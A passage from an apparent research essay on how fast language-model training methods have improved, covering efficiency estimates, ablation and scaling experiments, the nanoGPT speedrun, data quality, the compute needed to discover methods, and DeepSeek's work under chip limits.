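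Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were largely responsible for Scher's result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah conceded this but still thought the method unreliable because its results vary so widely. He agreed that 3-fold was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

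### Costs and shortcuts that the data miss

Companies seldom disclose how much compute they use for post-training, and how this affects an estimate depends on how the researchers measure performance. The 2024 study looked only at pre-training, so it missed later gains such as those from reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10-fold for early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. Scher's scores include those gains, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute used to achieve them. He thinks post-training added less than 10 per cent to the compute of most models in his data, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

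Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 11 times less training compute than Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks. But it generated about seven times as many tokens, and by Scher's estimate the tests cost about 11 times as much to run. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain in training efficiency, since the two models performed about equally well before post-training.

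Distillation can greatly reduce a model's apparent training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. The 2025 benchmark study tried to exclude distilled models. Including them lowered the central estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold, so distillation may not explain that result. However, companies don't always say which of their models are distilled, so some may have remained in the data.

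Developers may also tune models to the benchmarks or accidentally train on leaked test questions, which would make newer models look more capable than they are. Scher's index has a related problem because it gives weight to tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. Ho thinks tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, since models also improve on other tasks.

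These problems don't make it likely that methods and data have barely improved. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it scores far higher on the exam questions in MMLU. Ho estimates a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute in other GPT models. That comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI may have distilled the newer model from a larger one. Still, the evidence reasonably supports an estimate of "several-fold a year", though not a precise figure such as 3-fold or 10-fold.

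### How many ideas a fast rate represents

All these studies define algorithmic progress as the improvement not explained by training compute. It includes new designs, better data, better settings and distillation. Even a very fast rate therefore doesn't show that researchers found many separate ideas.

A 22,000-fold gain could come from about 105 improvements of 10 per cent each, or from five improvements of a little over sevenfold, with the same yearly rate of progress. Losing one of the small improvements would hardly matter, but losing one of the large ones could delay progress by nearly two years, unless someone else would soon have found it. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the Transformer alone had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the measured gain came from a few scale-dependent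 improvements, and better data may explain much of the rest.

The estimates also can't show how fast methods would have improved if researchers had had fewer chips. The calculation that better methods and data would add 0.3 capability points a year holds training compute constant, but it doesn't account for the growing amounts of research compute that companies used to find those methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that algorithmic progress depends on research compute and not on the number of researchers, and they still estimate a rate of 3.5-fold a year. Someone who thinks compute limits AI progress can therefore also accept that algorithms are improving rapidly.

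## Experiments that trace where the efficiency gains came from

Trends in published models show roughly how fast methods improved, but not which methods were responsible. Finding that out requires training models with and without each method. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the main changes in language modelling between 2012 and 2023, a period over which Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain. Most of the changes saved little compute. Most of the total gain came from two changes that save more as training runs get larger.

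### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a working system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. They retuned the learning rate for each resulting model and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every model reached.

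| Modern choice | Older or simpler alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer, which steadies training | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original Transformer's wave-based encoding | 1.44 |
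| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU, a simpler function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified rescaling formula | Standard layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Any common schedule for lowering the learning rate | Any other | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled the model's efficiency, and their benefits overlap. To measure the overlap, the researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the fitted curves gave a ratio of only 1.33. By that measure, reverting all four components reduced efficiency less than moving the rescaling step alone. Individual training runs gave a ratio of 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

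Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network. Multiplying the separate gains also overestimates the saving over the longer period from an LSTM to a modern Transformer. It predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, because the surrounding parts don't suit it. Developers choose the components of a model to work together, so an experiment that removes one can overstate its contribution. If nobody had invented rotary encoding, developers would have adapted the rest of the model to its absence, and the loss might well have been smaller than the 44 per cent in the table.

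Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran similar tests on larger models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalisation had a gain of 1.84 in the smaller model and 1.42 in the larger one, and rotary encoding had gains of 1.87 and 1.35. Combining both with FlashAttention, a faster way to do the same attention calculation on a chip, gave gains of 3.48 and 1.80. The combined gain fell by almost half as the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with Sanderson and colleagues' classification of these methods as "compute-independent" because they helped at both sizes. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish learning.

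### How a gain can grow with compute

A method that shifts the curve of loss against compute without changing its slope gives the same efficiency gain at every scale. If the method makes the curve steeper, the gain grows with compute, even if nobody improves the method further.

An invented example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that an old method's reducible loss, meaning the part above the irreducible minimum, is proportional to C^−0.08, and a new method's is proportional to C^−0.10. The curves cross at some amount of compute, where both methods do equally well. If that amount is the unit of compute, the new method matches the old one when

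C_new^−0.10 = C_old^−0.08

and therefore C_new = C_old^0.8. The gain is C_old divided by C_new, which is C_old^0.2. When the old method uses 1,000 units, the new one needs about 250, a gain of 4. When the old method uses 100 million units, the new one needs about 2.5 million, a gain of 40. Below the crossover the new method is worse. If the old method uses a hundredth of a unit, the new one needs 2.5 times as much, and a researcher who tested it only at that size would probably discard it.

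In general, the gain is C^(1 − a/b), where C is compute, a is the old exponent and b is the new one. Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponents by training LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same web text. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, a ratio of about 0.72. The Transformer's gain therefore grows roughly as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

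That matches their experimental results. At a reducible loss of 3.4 (the 5.3 of the ablations minus 1.9), LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers. At a stricter target of 2.5, they needed 29 times as much. By the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 100 times more compute to get from the looser target to the stricter one, and 100^0.28 is 3.6, close to the ratio of 29 to 7.9. Extrapolating the curves to the largest models of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated 20 to 50 times from the original Transformer paper, which compared how much compute different systems used to reach similar translation quality.

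The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and switching optimisers barely changed the exponent either. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the smaller improvements as independent of scale. This is an approximation, because even the difference between 0.089 and 0.093, taken literally, would double the gain over a ten-million-fold increase in compute.

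Sanderson and colleagues also tested directly whether gains depend on scale, with weaker results. They tried multi-query attention, which stores less information about earlier text, and sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the others. Both had gains well below 1 in the smaller model (0.67 and 0.52) and close to 1 in the larger one (0.93 and 0.96). But multi-query attention is mainly meant to make finished models more efficient to run, and these tests measured only training. The larger-model figures are also inconsistent with the reported losses. Both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps, which should put their gains above 1 by the paper's definition.

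### The correction to model size

The other scale-dependent change was the switch to the Chinchilla rule, under which parameters and training tokens grow at about the same rate. Under the earlier Kaplan rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute.

Kaplan's team had fitted their rule to fairly small models, and at those sizes it works well. The two rules then move apart, and a developer who keeps following the older one trains a model that is increasingly too large for its text. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the wasted compute by applying the Kaplan rule and using the Chinchilla scaling law to predict the resulting loss. They used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. Repeating the calculation with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected gives smaller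 gains:

| Training compute | Gain with the original constants | Gain with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 | 8 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is partly why the correction took until 2022. The mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and researchers found it fairly soon after that. Finding it also required an expensive series of large runs.

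The gain is hypothetical for many models, because nobody outside the companies knows which rule their developers followed. Some models may have been even further from the best ratio than the Kaplan rule implies.

### Adding up the gains

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They extend their curves to that size and estimate that replacing an LSTM with a Transformer sized by the Kaplan rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts it by another factor of 3.7. The remaining changes together account for a factor of 2.6, which includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, an estimate taken from other studies. Mixture of experts splits parts of a network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token.

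Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, allowing for rounding. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total are calculated from their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total, and the move from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, less of the gain would come from the Chinchilla rule and more from the Transformer, but the total and the 88 per cent would not change. Instead of training a Transformer sized by the Kaplan rule, the researchers calculated its efficiency by dividing the efficiency of an optimally sized Transformer by the Chinchilla gain.

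A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the study by Ho and colleagues. The figures 3,360 and 22,000 differ by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think this gap could come from better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, many small tricks, or errors in their own exponents.

The same published ideas brought much smaller efficiency gains to people who trained small models than to companies with large budgets. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the 7.9-fold gain rises to only about 76-fold even with generous estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenisation. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the methods in the reconstruction made training about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

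The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers on more compute every year and never changes the method. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year over an LSTM but stays at 2-fold over an ordinary Transformer. In a trend that starts in 2012, growth in compute can therefore look like steady progress in ideas.

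### Limits of the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 2023 estimate extends the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute, so small errors in the exponents lead to very large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent narrower or wider. They got totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they did not. The finding that two changes dominate held under these variations, but the total is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The abstract on the ICML website comes from an earlier version of the paper and still gives 6,930-fold.

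Exponents also vary between studies. The Transformer exponent of 0.093 agrees with a replication that found values from 0.092 to 0.106, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 using different text and a different tokenizer.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might make an LSTM's curve steeper. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam (AdamW's predecessor) for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, counting FLOP leaves out one of the Transformer's main advantages. Unlike a recurrent network, a Transformer can process all the tokens in a text at once during training, so it can make efficient use of many more chips.

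The twofold estimate for mixture of experts looks the most likely to be wrong, and it may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the AI research non-profit Forethought, cites two later scaling studies that found the benefit grows with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 7- to 11-fold gain, though the upper figure comes from comparing the chip-hours for two companies' models that differed in many other ways. Raising the estimate from 2 to 7 would strengthen the main conclusion, increasing the scale-dependent share to about 97 per cent and the reconstructed total to nearly 12,000-fold, much closer to the 22,000-fold estimate.

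### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, seems at first to contradict the finding that methods improved slowly for small models. Since May 2024, entrants have tried to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a fixed loss that matches the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The initial time to beat was 45 minutes.

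METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together, these records cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up in under two years. The average record was less than 5 per cent faster than the one before.

New ideas accounted for little of the speed-up. Methods taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast, and heavily adapted methods made it a further 3.0 times as fast. Ideas that originated in the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6, equivalent to about 30 per cent a year. Many early entries brought the starting code up to date with published research. One record came from upgrading a software library, and another cut the time substantially by adopting a newly released tool for computing attention. METR rated most of the improvements as shallow or moderate and attributed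 a roughly 21-fold speed-up to those improvements.

The one clear breakthrough was Muon, an optimiser invented for the third record and later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. So a method found on a small model can transfer to a large one, although most of the other speedrun tricks have not been tested on large models. The record list includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

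Gundlach's analysis of the speedrun, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that the compute needed for GPT-2-level performance fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. That rate implies a 6.77-fold reduction from 2019 to 2023, while the earlier experiments predict only 2.85-fold. He thinks the experiments probably missed some improvements and that some speedrun tricks suit only this model size or benchmark. Such tricks neither work equally well at every scale nor become more useful with scale, and his study of famous innovations would have left them out.

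A package of changes later cut the record to 39.9 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then cut it to 6.7 seconds on 28 October, about 400 times faster than the starting point. This single improvement reduced the time by a larger percentage than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined.

The idea was to give the model hints about which token comes next. While the main chips trained the model, the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, built a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The model receives the likeliest ones as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This works because web text is repetitive. Some passages from *Moby-Dick*, the Bible and other works appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On these, a model without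 hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the model with hints. Most of the overall improvement came from more ordinary phrases.

This idea took little compute and produced a very large measured gain, the sort of case that people have in mind when they argue that ideas are the binding constraint. But much of the gain came from looking text up rather than from learning faster, and the table draws on far more text than the model trains on. A low loss on repeated phrases might not make a model any better at reasoning or writing code. Brunborg's result therefore doesn't show a sixfold saving for language models in general.

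### Better data

The ablations and scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used a single dataset, so they don't measure how much progress came from better training text. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published an experiment on this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public dataset. They then trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they judged the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

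At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset came from a crawl of the whole web, and its creators had trained a separate program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

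The gains from the newer data and the newer recipe overlap. Together, the two changes improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. The ablations had shown a similar overlap between components of the Transformer. Because of the overlap, the shares credited to data and models depend somewhat on which change comes first.

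Patel and his co-author warned against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication between chips can become too slow. A method that prevents these failures may save almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but be essential for a run ten million times larger. If they are right, experiments on small models miss much of the value of model research.

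Gains from better data may also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text. A larger one can learn from a wider range of material, and heavy filtering may leave it with too little training data. Forethought cites one study in which the benefit of filtering fell as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. A 12-fold gain in this experiment therefore doesn't imply that the leading companies gained as much.

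Gundlach's speedrun analysis gives another reason for caution about crediting efficiency gains to the quality of the text itself. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 model on a test of everyday reasoning using fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on many passes over a small dataset, while Karpathy had enough text to use each page once. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that better text would account for only about a 2- to 4-fold gain with dataset size held fixed, and that the rest came from having more text and using it sensibly.

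*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on AI researcher Beren Millidge's broader argument that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really data progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but perform vastly better. He attributes this to Qwen3's training data, which includes large amounts of text that closely resembles the tasks people test, including computer-generated math and coding problems. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and would probably do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

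Millidge based this mainly on his experience in the field. He suggested testing it by crossing old and new recipes with old and new datasets, and expected the data to matter more. Patel's experiment did essentially that, and its results support Millidge's view for small models and easy benchmarks. But it used only selections of public web text, so it did not directly test the expert-written and synthetic data that Millidge considers most important for recent models.

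The usual reply is that finding better data also takes ideas and experiments. To filter web pages with a trained program, for example, researchers had to come up with the idea, decide what the program should look for, and test it by training models on the pages it selected. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, has noted that many past improvements in datasets look like the results of this kind of trial and error, which automated researchers could also do. If so, progress in data depends on research compute just as progress in architecture does. A published recipe for filtering the web is also as easy to copy as any other published method. Expert-written data is harder to copy, because a rival that knows how a company commissioned its questions still has to pay experts to write new ones.

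Some data gains come directly from compute. When a large model improves, the smaller models distilled from it can improve too, with no change in the method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling about 3-fold a year.

Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. The same essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more efficiently, and 8 from better data. The total saving is well documented, but the factors are informed guesses that fit it, and nobody has measured them separately. Like Patel's experiment, the guesses give data a somewhat larger role than the learning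 algorithm at this scale.

### A few ideas whose value grew with compute

A few ideas can produce what looks like a decade of steady algorithmic progress if training runs keep growing, and this is the most useful result for the compute view. Without larger runs, much of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have gone unused. The small improvements that researchers regularly publish added far less together than their separate results suggest, and many could substitute for one another.

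The same curves show why the Transformer mattered. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the increase takes a little over five years with Transformers and more than seven with LSTMs, and each further halving adds the same delay again. The estimated 352-fold reduction in required compute in 2023 equals about four years of that growth. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so more chips would not have made it unnecessary.

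Scale-dependence also changes the effect of a late discovery. If the gain were constant, an idea that triples efficiency today would also triple it in two years. Forethought points out that a scale-dependent idea becomes more valuable and easier to notice during the delay. In 2026, a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so a researcher wouldn't need much skill to see the difference. Growth in compute thus makes such ideas more replaceable, but it also increases the efficiency lost without them.

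That argument holds only if somebody tries the idea at a large enough scale. A larger budget makes a good method's advantage easier to see, but somebody still has to think of the method, and developers may be reluctant to devote a large run to a design that did worse than the standard one in small tests.

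## How much compute it took to find the ideas now in use

If ideas come out of experiments, a shortage of chips also means a shortage of ideas. How much this matters depends on how much compute it takes to find a useful method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute it took to find 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. About half of the methods took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

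### The published experiments

For each method, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced the method, and added up the results. He also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. A new way of dividing a model among thousands of chips may take only a few training steps to test, so the test uses very little total compute, but nobody can run it without the chips.

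| Method | Year | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which cuts words into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training memory over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not known |
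| DeepSeekMoE, a form of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Not known |

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, trained all its models on one machine with eight GPUs released in 2016. A single H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak speed could repeat every experiment in the paper in about a day and a half.

Nine of the 36 methods took negligible compute to find. Most of these carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without fully training a model.

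Barnett then considered what would have happened if governments had capped researchers' compute. Limiting each method to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

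That conclusion is weaker if both limits apply at once, as they would in a real shortage. Of the nine methods that took negligible compute, five needed more hardware than eight H100s. Most of the other 27 took more compute than GPT-2. Based on the published figures, only about a dozen of the 36 are clearly within both limits, although the hardware is unknown for 13.

Excluding methods that took negligible compute, the compute used to develop a typical method grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. The growth may mean that ideas are getting harder to find, or that researchers run bigger experiments when they have more chips. Barnett found that total compute rose with hardware capacity, which fits the second explanation. Training compute for notable models grew faster, at about 4.1-fold a year,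 so developing a typical method now takes less compute relative to training the models that use it.

### What the count leaves out

Papers mostly report what worked. If 99 attempts failed for every success, and each used as much compute as the success, the search for the Transformer would have taken 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about five months. For DeepSeekMoE, the same assumption gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI estimates for the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Failed experiments therefore add much more compute to the search for recent methods than to the search for older ones.

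The count also omits most later work to confirm that a method holds up in large models. Barnett's figure for the Chinchilla scaling law is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, so it can't include the large run that demonstrated the law. The count leaves out earlier research too, such as the years of work on attention that preceded the Transformer.

Methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret are missing, and they may have taken far more compute to develop. Post-training methods are also missing. Barnett thinks they may have taken less compute to develop because post-training itself used less, but companies have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

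Barnett's figures are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but they may overstate the compute needed. The researchers had little reason to limit their compute use, and some could probably have made the same discovery with less. With fewer chips, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

### Results that change with scale

OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4.5 show why confirming that a method works can take much more compute than inventing it. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of the model's pre-training, warned that many small-scale successes fail at large scale. In a discussion OpenAI filmed, the team described "a number of very large de-risking runs", according to *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the video. According to a column by the Japanese company Timewell, OpenAI started from GPT-4's known configuration, added changes one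 at a time, and checked whether each still helped as the models grew. This work began about a year before the final run. Even so, how differently the changes scaled surprised the team, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's automated summary of the video.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and traced many claimed speed-ups to insufficient tuning of settings such as the learning rate. With fair tuning, the best alternatives to AdamW gave only modest speed-ups, which shrank to 1.1-fold for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

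But the shrinkage may itself result from poor tuning, since the settings that suit a small model usually don't suit a large one. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), researchers tuned Muon and two similar optimisers on a model with 190 million parameters, then used a formula to adjust the settings for larger models. The speed-up over AdamW stayed at about 1.4-fold up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a simpler formula, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1-fold.

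A researcher who used the simpler formula might have concluded that Muon doesn't scale. A better theory of how to transfer settings can therefore save a company some expensive experiments, so ideas can partly substitute for research compute. But both studies tested only models far smaller than the leading ones.

Small-scale tests can also make a good method look useless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, would plausibly have been of little use on a model the size of GPT-2, as would training it to reason. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that people could have had these ideas while working at small scale, and in some cases did, but needed larger models to find out whether they worked. Sanderson and colleagues trace the basic idea of mixture of experts, which divides a model into sub-networks, to 1991. It became important for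 language models only after researchers had much larger models and efficient ways of spreading the sub-networks over many chips.

### What companies spend on experiments

The published experiments behind all 36 methods used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That much compute would cost roughly $3 million on H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak, at $2 an hour each. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute, excluding the final training runs of released models, which is more than a thousand times as much.

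Failed experiments and large-scale tests probably explain only part of that gap, because OpenAI's figure covers more than work on pre-training methods. The figure is also partly a guess. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the $1 billion being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion in all. OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on serving users.

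The exact amounts are less certain than the finding that final runs took a small share of the total. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive model of the period. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the highest value in each range, the run cost about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the total.

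OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing it probably took more once experiments are included. According to Epoch AI's survey of who uses AI chips, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

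These budgets suggest that companies value knowing what to train. In 2024, OpenAI could have moved chips from experiments to a much larger final run, but chose not to. However, a large budget doesn't show how much the last experiment contributed, or that twice as many experiments would have produced twice as many useful methods. More chips also may not solve every problem. The GPT-4.5 team said compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but data had since come to limit some parts of the work more than compute did.

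### DeepSeek's response to a chip shortage

DeepSeek is the best-known developer to have built a strong model while short of chips. Its chief executive said the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower connections to other chips.

DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,000 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, and Sanderson and colleagues judge its performance to be similar to that of DeepSeek's model or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and the two models differ in many ways, so the elevenfold difference doesn't measure the value of any one method.

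Several of DeepSeek's methods reduced the work its chips had to do. One was mixture of experts, which in an earlier test let a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters match Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 using 40 per cent of the compute. V3 also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory and are faster to process and move. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier text, which mainly saves memory when people use the finished model.

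Mixture of experts makes another shortage worse, though, because the sub-networks sit on different chips that have to exchange a lot of data, and the H800 has limited capacity for this. DeepSeek used scheduling methods that reduce the time chips spend waiting for one another, and warp specialisation, in which some of a chip's threads can move data while others calculate. It also developed a way to balance the load so that a few heavily used sub-networks don't hold up the rest.

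Barnett attributes 12 of the 17 methods he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 to researchers outside DeepSeek, and warp specialisation comes from a 2014 academic paper. He thinks the list probably overstates DeepSeek's share because developers tend to cite their own work.

DeepSeek still had plenty of compute. Its sets of experiments on DeepSeekMoE, multi-head latent attention and multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens ahead) each took between 1.2 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, at least 3,000 times as much as the Transformer paper used. Each set would have taken 1.5 to 2.5 years on eight H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak. DeepSeek was short of chips only by comparison with companies such as OpenAI, whose GPT-4.5 took roughly 30 to 140 times as many chip-hours to train as V3.

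### Having an idea, proving it and profiting from it

Having an idea takes little or no compute. A doctoral student with one good machine could have run the Transformer experiments. Academic researchers produced seven of Barnett's 36 methods, including AdamW, RMSNorm and FlashAttention. People looking for new ideas usually lack time and knowledge of what to try more than they lack chips.

To prove an idea, researchers must show that it still helps in models large enough to matter. Experiments totalling 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in rented chips, which a start-up or a well-funded academic group can afford. One academic study in Barnett's catalogue, on training data, used slightly more compute. But a test at that scale may not convince a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run. Only companies with very large clusters can do the further de-risking that OpenAI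 did for GPT-4.5, and they decide which outside ideas get a test of that size.

To profit from an idea, a company needs enough chips to train a leading model and serve it to customers. The inventor of a method may therefore earn much less from it than a rival with more chips. Large companies have the greatest advantage with improvements whose benefits grow with scale.

Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can skip some testing of what is already known to work, and should therefore use a larger share of their research and development compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share, more than twice OpenAI's, fits this. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about the same level as Z.ai's when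 its video models are excluded. MiniMax and Z.ai could read everything their rivals published, and they still used most of their research and development compute for work other than final training runs.

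## Cheap techniques that get more from an existing model

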